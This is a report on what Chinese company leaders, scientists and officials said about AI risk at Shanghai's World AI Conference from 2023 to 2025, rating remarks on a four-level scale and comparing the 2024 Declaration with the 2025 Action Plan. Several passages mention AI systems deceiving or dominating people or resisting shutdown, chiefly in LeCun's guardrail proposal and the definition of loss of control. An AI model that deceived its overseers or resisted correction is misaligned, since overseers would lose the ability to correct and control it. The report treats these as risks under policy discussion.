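# What Chinese Company Leaders Said About AI Risk at Shanghai's World AI Conference, 2023–2025

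## What is the World AI Conference, and who decides what is said there?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai that combines a large trade exhibition with speeches by government officials, scientists and the heads of technology companies. Central ministries, national science bodies and the Shanghai government host it together. It started in 2018, and in 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its English title. Many of China's best-known company heads have spoken there, including Baidu's Robin Li and Tencent's Pony Ma, which makes it useful for comparing their statements about AI risk from year to year. The central government's backing for the event grew between 2023 and 2025, which may have made it easier for executives to talk openly about danger. Alternatively, scientists and officials may have given the warnings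 while executives kept to safe phrases. Either way, the remarks are hard to interpret, because an executive voicing a worry at a state conference can sound like one repeating the hosts' language.

### A trade fair that became a diplomatic stage

The conference grew out of industrial policy. In July 2017 the central government published its first national AI strategy, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai published its own plan within months. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces the conference to these two plans and describes how it slowly changed from a tool of domestic policy into a platform for China's ideas on governing AI worldwide.

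The first edition ran from 17 to 19 September 2018. *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2018) lists its hosts as the state planning agency, the science and industry ministries, the national internet regulator, the Chinese academies of sciences and of engineering, and the city of Shanghai. The 2019 edition was held in August, and a photograph in *Record number of companies attend global AI conference in Shanghai* (Li, Zhou and Gong, 2023) shows the 2022 edition under way on 1 September. The 2023 to 2025 editions were all held in July.

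The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) listed the same hosts for 2023, plus the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. The bigger change came in 2024, when the Foreign Ministry joined. UNIDO (2024), the United Nations agency for industrial development, listed it first among the hosts, which now also included the Education Ministry.

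The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is one of WAIC's hosts and has direct power over the companies whose founders speak there. A company cannot lawfully launch an AI model until the regulator accepts a filing for it (China Media Project, *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025).

The conference is also a trade fair. The 2023 exhibition had more than 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres, and the organisers planned over 100 procurement tour groups and more than 20 meetings to match buyers with sellers. By 2025 the fair had grown to 800 companies and over 70,000 square metres, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025 World AI Conference to be held in Shanghai* (2025). The programme also includes contests, awards and product demonstrations. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) divides it into four parts, only one of which is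 the speeches. Most companies come to sell something, and a speech that dwells on what could go wrong with their products could cost them sales.

### The tiers of the stage

Where a person speaks at WAIC matters nearly as much as what they say. The 2023 programme had one opening ceremony, one closing ceremony, two plenary sessions (one on technology, one on industry), ten themed forums with partner universities, and an open-ended number of further forums, which the organisers summarised as "1+1+2+10+N".

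The 2025 programme was organised similarly. *Special Edition*, a recap by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that runs its own forum at WAIC, identifies three sessions as especially authoritative. The first is the Main Forum, which several ministries back and which is in effect a continuation of the opening ceremony. The other two were plenaries held later on the first day. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, ran one on scientific frontiers with a district government and an academic alliance. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-supported network of Chinese institutions, ran the other, on development and safety. It was the first main forum or plenary with safety as an explicit subject; the three main forums of 2024 covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers.

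Below these, institutes, universities and companies put on more than 100 smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 16 on safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before, so the new plenary raised the subject's standing but did little to change its share of the programme. Tsinghua University's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) reports on one forum in this lower tier, held at Alibaba's riverside site in Shanghai. The tone can differ a good deal between tiers. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described officials and academics using "careful language" in a building across the street from the exhibition, while the smaller forums went deeper into how to govern AI agents.

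### How speakers get there

WAIC does not appear to have published any rule on how it picks speakers or whether anyone reads their speeches beforehand. Some documents about how the event is organized are public, as are some rules that bind its hosts and partners in other settings.

Companies take part in the preparations from early on. On 28 February 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization brought together city departments, district governments, conference partners and important exhibitors for the kick-off meeting of that year's conference. The host institution seems to draw up the guest list for smaller forums. A Chinese Academy of Sciences programme for a 2026 forum on materials science lists the speakers and names the academy as host and the office of the WAIC organising committee as "guiding unit". It is not known whether a guiding unit can veto speakers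 or is only credited.

Rules for similar events are stricter. The China Association for Science and Technology issued *关于进一步加强学术会议规范管理的五条措施* (November 2022), which told its member societies that organisers of academic meetings must vet the main speakers and what they present, assess ideological and public-opinion risks, and seek approval for participants from abroad. The notice also encourages questioning and debate. The association co-hosts WAIC, but the notice covers its societies' academic conferences and does not mention WAIC. *关于启用上海交通大学哲学社会科学类报告（含讲座、论坛）申报审批系统的通知* (2018) requires units of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a WAIC forum partner in 2023, to get approval for any social-science talk or forum they host, on or off campus. The request goes up to the unit's Communist Party secretary. Such a rule might well cover a panel on AI ethics but would not cover one on chips.

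The 2023 conference also took place during a national campaign against unruly forums. From March to July of that year, eleven departments, including the party's propaganda department and the internet regulator, inspected events run by government bodies, universities and companies. Their plan, which China's Ministry of Culture and Tourism set out in *论坛活动专项清理整治工作方案*, mostly targeted fake official events and money-making schemes, but it also covered forums with the wrong "orientation". China Media Project's *Ideas Worth Stopping* (2023) reports that the authorities cancelled TEDxGuangzhou, a well-established speaker event, late that July over "concerns about foreign interference". Neither the campaign nor the cancellation has any known link to WAIC, but companies' public-affairs staff would almost certainly have known about both.

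Together, these rules make some advance checking likely, especially for the opening ceremony. They are not evidence that anyone changed an executive's text. Nobody would need to change it if executives already know what their regulator wants to hear.

### Who came from the government

The officials at the conference's opening became more senior between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the senior figures were Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, the mayor, Gong Zheng, and a vice minister of industry, Xu Xiaolan. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranked official in the country, gave the opening address. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) that he then toured the exhibition and talked with the heads of companies and research institutes. Li returned in 2025, and Xi Jinping attended in person in 2026. The conference also issued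 official texts on AI governance, one in 2024 and another in 2025.

The rise in officials' rank at the conference was less steep than it looks. The 2023 audience already included Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. At the first conference, in 2018, Liu He, a vice premier and Politburo member, spoke, and Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, read aloud a letter from Xi. By 2020 the central government's speaker was Miao Wei of the industry ministry, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020*. The premier's attendance in 2024 was therefore partly a return to the level of 2018, although no premier had come before.

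### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes separate terms for Chinese engineers, defines safety as concerning the harm a system may do to the world around it, for example through failure or bad design, and security as concerning the harm that attackers and other threats may do to the system. A car that misjudges a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one that a hacker can steer has a security problem. In Chinese both are *anquan* problems, and readers have to rely on context to know which is meant.

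The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators differ on which to use. At the 2025 opening, Li Qiang called for a balance between development and *anquan*. China Daily, a state newspaper, translated this as "development and security". Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, wrote "development and safety", and TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025), which drew on a Chinese press report, translated it in substantially the same way. "Security" might make an English reader think of hackers and national defence, while "safety" might suggest accidents and runaway machines. Sometimes both translations appear in a single title. The English title of a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*,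 begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", and the Chinese uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety".

*Anquan* also has a meaning that neither English word suggests. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project, points to standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025, which list 31 main *anquan* risks for AI services. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Colville warns against reading Chinese pledges on *anquan* as agreement with Western researchers about catastrophic risk. His warning seems right for remarks that use the word without explanation. It applies less when a speaker describes a particular danger, such as a weapon or a system that people cannot switch off, because the description makes the meaning clear.

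The word "controllable" (可控), which often follows *anquan* in official phrases, is also vague. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An executive who promises "safe and controllable" AI therefore commits to very little that a listener could check.

### Four levels of risk talk

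The levels below sort remarks by how specific a danger each one names, which makes it easier to compare speakers across the three years. The levels are this reference's own and have no official or academic standing. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the remark names | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | "Large models will transform every industry, and we intend to lead." |
| 1 | A general formula | "We will keep AI safe, reliable and controllable." |
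| 2 | A specific present harm | "Criminals are cloning voices to cheat pensioners out of their savings." |
| 3 | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | "A future model could help someone build a pathogen, or could resist being shut down." |

Loss of control means that an advanced system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. If *anquan* is the only risk word in a remark, the remark belongs at level 1, whichever English word the translator chose. The scale measures which risks a speaker names, not how sincere the speaker is. A higher level is not a better grade, since a founder can talk about superhuman machines partly to advertise the power of the company's own.

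This report therefore gives a separate mark to any remark, at whatever level, that accepts a limit on the speaker's own firm. "We will not release this model until outside testers have cleared it" would earn the mark, but "The world needs rules for AI" would not, because it commits the speaker to nothing. The comparison covers founders, chairs, chief executives and other senior officers who speak for a company. The report counts academics and people who run state laboratories separately.

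### What the record leaves out

Full transcripts of WAIC speeches are rare. The 2025 plenary on development and safety has a complete recording, but much of the rest is available only through press summaries or official readouts. This is true even of the premier's speeches. Concordia AI reports that Li's full 2025 remarks, which covered some topics in more depth than the official summary, remain unpublished.

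The level assigned to a speech can depend on which summary is used. China Daily reported that Li named machine hallucination and deepfakes in a 2025 speech, which would make it level 2. Concordia AI's account of the same speech mentions only "risks and challenges" and the principle that humanity should always control AI, so the speech would be level 1 based on that account alone.

News outlets also choose which speakers to mention, as two accounts of the 2023 opening ceremony show. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), a Shanghai Daily story published by the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, features Huawei's rotating chairman and the head of Microsoft China. *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), a state-media report from Huanqiu, leaves both out and features the founders of the chip company Horizon Robotics and the AI start-up Moonshot.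 Of the onstage speakers whose remarks the two stories describe, only Elon Musk and the computer scientist Andrew Yao appear in both. The organisers also shape coverage through routine press arrangements. For 2025, the World AI Conference asked Chinese reporters for a state-issued press card and foreign reporters for a resident journalist's card or a journalist visa, and offered registered reporters news material and interview contacts (*2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启*, 2025).

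Groups that work on AI safety, by contrast, tend to pick out the warnings. Neither kind of source gives a fair sample, and the only account of some smaller forums is the host's own news item. These gaps weaken level 0 entries more than level 3 ones, because a press report of a level 3 remark is decent evidence that somebody made it, while a level 0 entry may only mean that the reporter left the warning out.

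## What did company leaders say about AI risk in July 2023?

The 2023 conference ran from 6 to 8 July and was the first since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese companies had been building rivals since then, and exhibitors showed more than 30 large models, the kind of system that ChatGPT runs on. A preview in Wen Hui Bao (2023), a Shanghai daily, named models from Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime, and described a special exhibition called "Towards artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work that people do, though speakers at the conference used the term loosely.

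The government's position on AI was still taking shape, and executives who spoke in July could not yet cite its rules for generative AI or its principles for governing AI worldwide. The internet regulator published the rules a week after the conference opened, and Xi Jinping announced the principles three months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which sets out those principles, mentions "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges".

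The table uses the four risk levels to rate the Chinese company speakers whose remarks the press described in some detail.

| Speaker | Position | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou | Founder, SenseTime | Opening ceremony | 0 |
| Yu Kai | Founder and chief executive, Horizon Robotics | Opening ceremony | Unrated |
| Hu Houkun (Ken Hu) | Rotating chairman, Huawei | Opening ceremony | 0 |
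| Yang Zhilin | Founder, Moonshot AI | Opening ceremony | 0 |
| Tang Daosheng (Dowson Tong) | Senior executive vice president, Tencent | First-day session | 2 |
| Wang Haifeng | Chief technology officer, Baidu | First-day session | 0 |
| He Xiaodong | Vice president, JD.com | First-day session | 0 |
| Xu Li | Chair and chief executive, SenseTime | SenseTime's own forum | 0 |
| Yang Hua | Director and vice president, CloudWalk | Forum on women in AI | 2 |
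| Xiao Zihao | Co-founder, RealAI | Newspaper comment | 1 |

This section leaves out the heads of MiniMax, Zhipu, 360 and iFlytek because we found no reliable account of what they said at this conference. They may have talked about risk at length.

### Chinese executives at the opening ceremony

Tang Xiao'ou founded SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI companies. Yicai Global (2023) introduced him as its founder, while Huanqiu called him a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His keynote, "Hello, Shanghai", sounds more like a professor's talk than a company founder's. According to Xinmin Evening News (2023), he told the stories of three of his former students and their part in the growth of deep learning. He also presented his team's three-dimensional model of a city, which users can edit by moving or removing buildings.

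Tang's one reported remark about the fear of AI was a joke. Before bed, he liked to listen to *xiangsheng*, a traditional form of comic dialogue, and he would ask himself how a machine could ever surpass such an interesting soul. "I don't believe it," he said. The Wen Hui Bao reporter offered this as comfort for people with "AI phobia". The remark is level 0 because Tang named no danger, but it shows that he doubted machines would outdo people at the things that make people interesting.

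Yu Kai, whose company makes chips for self-driving cars, spoke by video link with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. They discussed AGI, ethics and governance, so Yu had a better chance to talk about AI's dangers than anyone else in the table. The press reported only LeCun's side of the conversation, so any rating for Yu would be a guess.

Huawei's Hu Houkun based his speech on an old Chinese saying about reading ten thousand books and travelling ten thousand miles. The books stood for the data from which a model gets its basic knowledge, and the travelling for adapting the model to particular industries. His example was a weather model, trained on decades of records, that forecasts the coming week's global weather in seconds. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality carried a report of the speech that focused on computing power and Huawei's customers in finance, railways and medicine.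 Wang Ke (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, a report for China Securities Journal, focused on upgrading industry and helping research. The three reporters chose different details from Hu's speech and none mentioned a risk, so this level 0 rating is more certain than most.

Yang Zhilin spoke in a discussion among young researchers, both as the founder of Moonshot AI and as an assistant professor at Tsinghua University. He argued that the unsolved problems of large models have common causes, and that researchers should look for those instead of working on each problem separately. He also wondered whether AI could have a "collective memory", since chatbots at the time lost the context when a conversation ended. A system that remembers what its users tell it would raise privacy questions, but the accounts of the discussion do not mention any.

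### The model developers' other speeches

Tencent's Tang Daosheng was the most specific about risk among the large model developers. He said that a general-purpose model could solve 70 to 80 percent of the problems in a hundred different settings but might not fully meet a company's needs in any one of them. He said this gap mattered because customers expect professional services to be right, and a company that gives the public false information may face serious consequences. Xinmin Evening News (2023) also reported his concern that sensitive data could leak when companies train or use a model.

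Wrong answers and data leaks are specific present harms, so the remarks are level 2. They were also part of a sales pitch. Tencent was offering to help customers build smaller models, based on industry models and trained further on the customers' data, with encryption and access controls to stop leaks. Tang named only dangers that his product was supposed to reduce. Those dangers are still real, but the pitch helps explain why he raised them and no others. Tencent's research arm said more about AGI. In a report on ten AI trends, written with Tongji University and Tencent's cloud business, it claimed that large models were moving AI into the AGI stage. The trends the newspaper listed were about new products and more productive workers.

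Baidu's Wang Haifeng made a similar offer without the warnings. He said companies needed models for their own industries but found them too expensive and difficult to build. Baidu would build the models for them, much as a chip foundry makes chips that other firms design.

He Xiaodong of JD.com, the online retailer, opened his talk with a video of himself discussing AI on one of the company's live-streaming channels. He then revealed that both he and the presenter in the video were computer-generated. He said five minutes of footage were enough to copy a person's face, expressions, accent and tone of voice. The account of his talk describes this only as an achievement, but criminals can use the same technique for fraud. Two days after the talk, a columnist in Xinmin Evening News wrote that face-swapping incidents had already "sounded the alarm".

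SenseTime held its own forum on 7 July. In the agenda published by SenseTime (2023), Xu Li and his co-founder Wang Xiaogang were assigned the product launch, and ethics got the last half hour of the three-hour programme. Zhang Wang, the general counsel and chair of the company's ethics committee, had a ten-minute talk called "Foundation Model + Ethics", followed by a panel that included two Chinese scholars of law and public policy. Only the titles are available, so Zhang's talk has no rating, though it could have been the most serious treatment of risk by any company officer that week.

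In SenseTime's announcement of the launch, Xu spoke of "an explosive growth in industry demand" and of cutting the cost of using large models. The company said its strategy was aimed at AGI, and the forum's web page included a promise of AGI breakthroughs that would bring AI's benefits to everyone. SenseTime was one of the few Chinese firms at the conference to embrace AGI as a goal. Xu, its chief executive, did not associate AGI with danger in any remark that the company or the press reported.

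The bluntest statement about harm came from Yang Hua of CloudWalk, a facial-recognition company, at a much smaller event, a forum on women in AI. She said that AI was already replacing work at her firm. Xinmin Evening News reported that the research and development team was shrinking, mainly among junior staff, and that Yang expected juniors who did not improve their skills to end up leaving. This is a rare level 2 remark about the speaker's own company, but it includes no commitment to limit what the company does.

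The attribution is a little uncertain. In the same article, Yang describes a "digital double" that takes over routine presentations and makes up for her weak programming. Wen Hui Bao attributes almost the same words to Liang Gebi, a Microsoft vice president, so one of the reporters must have confused the two women. Both papers report that Yang talked about AI taking people's jobs, so the rating would stand even if the details about CloudWalk's staff came from someone else.

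Zhou Jian, who runs the start-up Lanma Technology, said that AI would replace white-collar workers in stages and might change a company's staffing from a pyramid to a diamond, with fewer people at the bottom. Xiao Zihao of RealAI said that large models were hard to put to use because they were in a phase of "wild growth" and nobody had yet found the right balance between applications, risks and rules.

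Companies also used AI risk to promote products. Ant Group, the payments company, and Tsinghua University released a testing platform that uses one generative model to look for faults in another. It checks for hundreds of risks in data security, content security and ethics, and the organisers chose it as one of the conference's star exhibits. A Chinese company could evidently discuss AI's dangers publicly and in considerable detail when it had a remedy to offer. But in their reported remarks, none of these executives accepted a limit on their own firm.

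### Musk, LeCun and the other foreign guests

Two foreigners speaking by video named the largest dangers in the reported speeches. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said that the world's digital computing power was growing explosively while that of human brains was not, so people's share of the planet's total thinking capacity would keep shrinking. He expected robots to outnumber people one day. He set a much higher bar for AGI than most people do, defining it as a computer intelligence smarter than all humans. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced computers running such a "superintelligence" would be more capable than people, he said, and that carried risks. He wanted regulation to keep them in order.

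Jiemian's *WAIC 2023: AI, LLMs, and more hopes for the future* (2023) gives Musk's warning in his own English. He said there was "some chance of a negative future" and that people should do everything possible to prevent it. This is a level 3 remark, but a vague one, because Musk did not explain how a superintelligence might do harm. He also asked little of his own company, Tesla, which he said was not focusing on AGI. He spent the rest of the speech advertising Tesla's robots and self-driving cars. Six days later he announced xAI, which does work on AGI.

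The Star's *Elon Musk lauds China's AI prowess while warning of tech's dangers* (2023) led with Musk's call for more regulatory oversight. In Chinese coverage, Huanqiu's reporter kept the growing ratio and the idea of a critical moment for civilisation but left out the risk and the call for regulation, so a reader who saw only that version would put Musk at level 0. Wang Ke's report mentioned only robots and self-driving. Wen Hui Bao printed the warning, but under a headline about how well China does things once it makes up its mind.

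LeCun, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, agreed with Musk that the subject was worth discussing but disagreed with him about nearly everything else. He said that there was no AGI anywhere and that every intelligence is specialised. In his view, the models people were excited about predicted the next word or frame and were not a path to human-like intelligence. For future systems, he proposed building in goals that act as guardrails, so that a machine would have to be honest, defer to people and avoid deceiving or dominating them. He said that breaking these rules should produce something like fear or pain in the machine. Because the engineering would be very hard, he suggested starting in a simulated environment with an AI about as clever as a mouse and learning to make it behave well before moving up to the level of dogs and monkeys.

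LeCun's remarks are also level 3, because machines that deceive and dominate people are a loss-of-control risk, though he was confident that engineers could solve the problem. He rejected strict regulation outright. In an extract published by Wen Hui Bao, he called open source the only way to make AI safe, good and useful in the long run. Open source means releasing AI systems for anyone to use and modify. He expected that people would soon deal with the digital world through AI assistants, which would become a store of all human knowledge. He argued that if a few companies controlled these assistants, they would control what everyone learns, so the systems need to draw on many sources, which requires openness.

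This is a reasonable argument against concentrated power, but it is weaker as an argument about misuse. Anyone who can modify an open model can also remove its guardrails, so the two halves of LeCun's proposal conflict on this point. Open release was also Meta's strategy. In the newspaper's extract, LeCun recommends ever larger language models as the best route to human-level AI, which contradicts what Xinmin Evening News reported him saying. The editors probably garbled his description of a view he was rejecting.

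The other foreign guests went no further than the Chinese company leaders in warning about AI risk. Hou Yang, Microsoft's head for Greater China, listed the company's six principles for responsible AI, including fairness, safety and transparency, and called for technology companies to cooperate. His remarks rate as level 1. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, said he saw no sign that strong AI would arrive soon. He described AI as an extension of the person using it and said that people who think too much may miss many opportunities.

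Yicai Global reported that Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, and Saifur Rahman, the head of the engineering association IEEE, discussed "the safety of AI". China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023) described the same conversation as being about technological cooperation. Neither report quotes the conversation, so its reported topic doesn't show how much either speaker said about risk.

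### What the scientists and officials added

Chinese scientists criticised current AI more sharply than the executives did. Zhang Bo, honorary head of Tsinghua's AI institute, said he had asked an early version of ChatGPT for the words of the Tsinghua University song, and it made them up. He then typed in the correct lyrics and asked again several times, but every answer was still nonsense.

Zhang drew three criticisms of such systems from this and similar experience: errors are unavoidable, rewording a question can completely change the answer, and the system cannot detect its own mistakes, which makes them hard to correct. He nonetheless saw "sparks" of AGI in ChatGPT because it could converse much as a person does and was not confined to one subject, though he thought it fell short of AGI because it could do this only with language. Even its developers could not explain where its abilities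 came from, and he thought working this out was the key to further progress. He ended with the official formula that China's next generation of AI should be safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable, but he had already described in detail how such systems are unreliable. His remarks are level 2.

Qiao Yu of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory spoke at a forum on generative AI the next day. He said that deep learning was still a "black box" and that models had grown from around ten billion adjustable values to more than a trillion. He added, "We don't yet understand it, but in fact we are already applying it everywhere." He named no particular victim or accident, so his comment falls somewhere between levels 1 and 2. It was still more pointed about the industry than anything a large company's representative is known to have said on stage. Experts at the forum agreed that AI did not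 yet threaten human life but thought that worries about safety had some basis.

Other scientists spoke more about general principles or research. According to CGTN's *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023), He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said trustworthy AI needs, among other things, secure data, explainable algorithms and systems whose behaviour someone can answer for. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao spoke about a colleague's faster way of training robots and about machines with several senses. He said AGI still had a long way to go.

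Even at a forum on the "opportunities and risks" of AGI for industry, the risks described in published reports were about electricity. Dai Qionghai, a Tsinghua engineer, told the audience that computing could use 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, or 5 percent of the world's power generation, and suggested chips that compute with light as the solution.

The most practical work on risk came from Tongji University, whose researchers released guidelines on the ethics of large models and a framework for assessing the risks of generative AI. They and a team from Baidu also published a study of the legal questions around fully self-driving cars. Baidu had an interest in settling those questions because it was developing such cars at the time.

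Officials said little about risk that executives could build on. Xu Xiaolan, the vice minister of industry, spoke in her opening address about the size of the AI industry and the government's plans for home-grown chips and models. She mentioned no dangers in her reported remarks. The pattern of officials and scientists warning while executives reassure was therefore only half in place in 2023. Chinese scientists did point out present flaws, but in the available accounts only Musk and LeCun raised extreme risks, and LeCun did so mainly to explain how to avoid them.

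The executives may have said little about AI risk simply because they were more interested in its practical uses, whoever their hosts were. Wen Hui Bao's reporter heard much more talk about regulating AI than in earlier years, but also noticed that most of the speakers thought it too early to discuss AGI and wanted to concentrate on putting AI to work in industry. People who believed that had little reason to bring up machines that escape human control. The executives were also launching products in front of potential customers that week and waiting for the regulator's final rules, so a wish to sell or to be cautious would have led them to give much the same speeches.

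## What did the 2024 Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan say about risk?

By July 2023, China had published position papers on military AI and on AI ethics, but no general statement of how it wanted the world to govern AI. By the end of July 2025 there were three such statements, two of them from the conference: the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance (4 July 2024) and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (26 July 2025). An executive who repeats an official phrase about danger takes little political risk, so these texts show roughly what a cautious speaker could say about it. Neither mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Other official Chinese documents from the same period mention some of these dangers, and one of them is older than the Declaration.

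### The 2023 Initiative

The first of the three texts was the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, China's summit for the countries in its infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked the UN to circulate it to member states (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

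Much of the Initiative is about equal access to AI and respect for national sovereignty. In the English text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it also says that organisations that research and develop AI, which would include most of the companies on the WAIC stage, should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and make their systems easier to explain and predict. The Initiative warns about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, and it asks the major powers to be prudent with military AI. From October 2023, Chinese executives could therefore quote Xi's own initiative when they talked about keeping AI under human control.

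### The Shanghai Declaration

Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Declaration at the 2024 opening ceremony, according to Concordia AI (2024). The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is short, with five parts on AI development, AI safety, the system of governance, public participation and literacy, and quality of life. Development comes first and has seven paragraphs, compared with five for safety.

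The Declaration's safety section begins with data security and privacy, which it treats as especially important. It then says that people should be able to review, monitor and trace AI, and that countries should set up "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and ethical review of research. Testing by risk level generally means stricter checks for systems that could do more harm. The Declaration does not define the levels or specify what tests should look for, and it says countries should make their own rules "in light of their national conditions".

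The rest of this part covers the use of AI to do harm, including hacking, malware, disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. It also lists illegal activities by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. This is the closest the Declaration comes to catastrophic misuse, but "illegal activities" could mean anything from online fraud to a chemical attack, and the text does not mention weapons or mass casualties. All these misuse risks are level 2 on the four-level scale.

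The Declaration also addresses job losses, though in the part on development, where it promises to "closely watch and mitigate the impact of AI on employment". In 2023, Yang Hua of CloudWalk had talked about AI replacing junior staff at her company. After July 2024, a speaker who raised the same worry could cite the Declaration.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that the Declaration "was developed to extend and implement" the principles of the 2023 Initiative (Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*). The wording supports this, since testing by risk level, the demand that AI be open to review and tracing, and the list of terrorists, extremists and criminals all come almost unchanged from the Initiative.

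The 2024 Declaration has no sentence telling developers to keep their systems under human control, so on this subject it is weaker than the text it was supposed to extend. The nearest phrase is "human decision-making and supervision", which comes in a sentence about using AI tools to prevent AI risks. The Declaration does call for AI to be controllable, so its drafters may have thought they had covered the point.

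### The Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), available in English from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out a year after the Declaration and is longer, with 13 points. The first four call for seizing AI's opportunities, encouraging innovation, spreading AI through industry and building infrastructure. The next five cover open source, data, energy, technical standards and use by public bodies. Point 10 covers safety, and the last three cover the United Nations, help for developing countries and the involvement of companies and researchers.

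Point 10 has more practical detail than anything in the Declaration. It calls for:

- timely risk assessments, with measures to match what they find;
- a system for testing AI risks, with different rules for different types and levels of risk;
- sharing of information about threats, and preparation for emergencies;
- more research spending, to make AI safer and easier to interpret (that is, to help people understand why a system produced a given result);
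- ways to trace AI services, so as to prevent misuse.

The item on sharing information is more specific in Chinese. The official English lists "the sharing of information", without saying what kind, alongside emergency response to safety risks and threats. The Chinese text, which Huanqiu carried from the Xinhua news agency, calls for mechanisms to share "threat information" (威胁信息) and handle emergencies. Cybersecurity firms use the same term when they warn each other about attacks. The plan may mean that kind of warning, or it may mean that developers should tell each other when a model does something dangerous. The word *anquan* doesn't show which, because it covers both safety and security. In the same point, the official translators translated it as "safety" in the heading and "secure" in the item on development standards.

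Other points in the plan also address safety. Point 5 supports open source but calls for an "open-source compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. It limits the free exchange of technology to "non-sensitive" resources without defining "sensitive". The definition could matter a great deal to Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to use, because a broad one might cover their most capable models. Point 9 calls for public bodies to regularly check the safety of the AI they use in health care, education and transport. Point 12 proposes platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety tests, so that a model might not need testing again in every country.

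Point 11 names the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. It supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and calls for both to start work early. The White House had published its own AI plan a few days before. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compared the two plans and found that the American one emphasised US leadership in setting global standards, while the Chinese one emphasised the UN and help for poorer countries.

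### Comparing the two texts

| | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Data theft and leaks, hacking, malware, disinformation, use by terrorists and criminals, effects on jobs | Data and privacy problems, bias and discrimination, energy and water use, "misuse and abuse" |
| Who must act | Mainly governments; industry should write "self-discipline norms" | "All parties", mainly governments and standards bodies |
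| What binds companies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Human control | "Human decision-making and supervision" | Only "controllability" |
| AGI | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent |
| Catastrophic misuse | Terrorists' "illegal activities"; no weapons named | Absent |

The Action Plan says more than the Declaration about how to manage risks but less about what the risks are. It omits terrorists, hackers, disinformation and job losses. The Declaration warned of "misuse, abuse or malicious use", which the plan shortened to "misuse and abuse". The Chinese word for "misuse", 误用, suggests using something wrongly more than using it to hurt people.

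Concordia AI described the plan's safety proposals as detailed and read them as strong support for measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols. This is a fair description of the measures. Governments would need the same kinds of measures to deal with severe risks, and the drafters may have had such risks in mind. But a company head who quoted the plan would be promising tests and information-sharing without having to say what the tests were for, so the remark would belong at level 1. Quoting the 2024 Declaration's line on disinformation would reach level 2.

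Each text came out on the first day of its conference, so executives who spoke that morning had probably written their speeches without seeing it, unless the organisers had shown them a draft. This limits how much either text can explain about those speeches. The Declaration is more useful for understanding what people said in 2025 than in 2024.

### Li Qiang's two speeches

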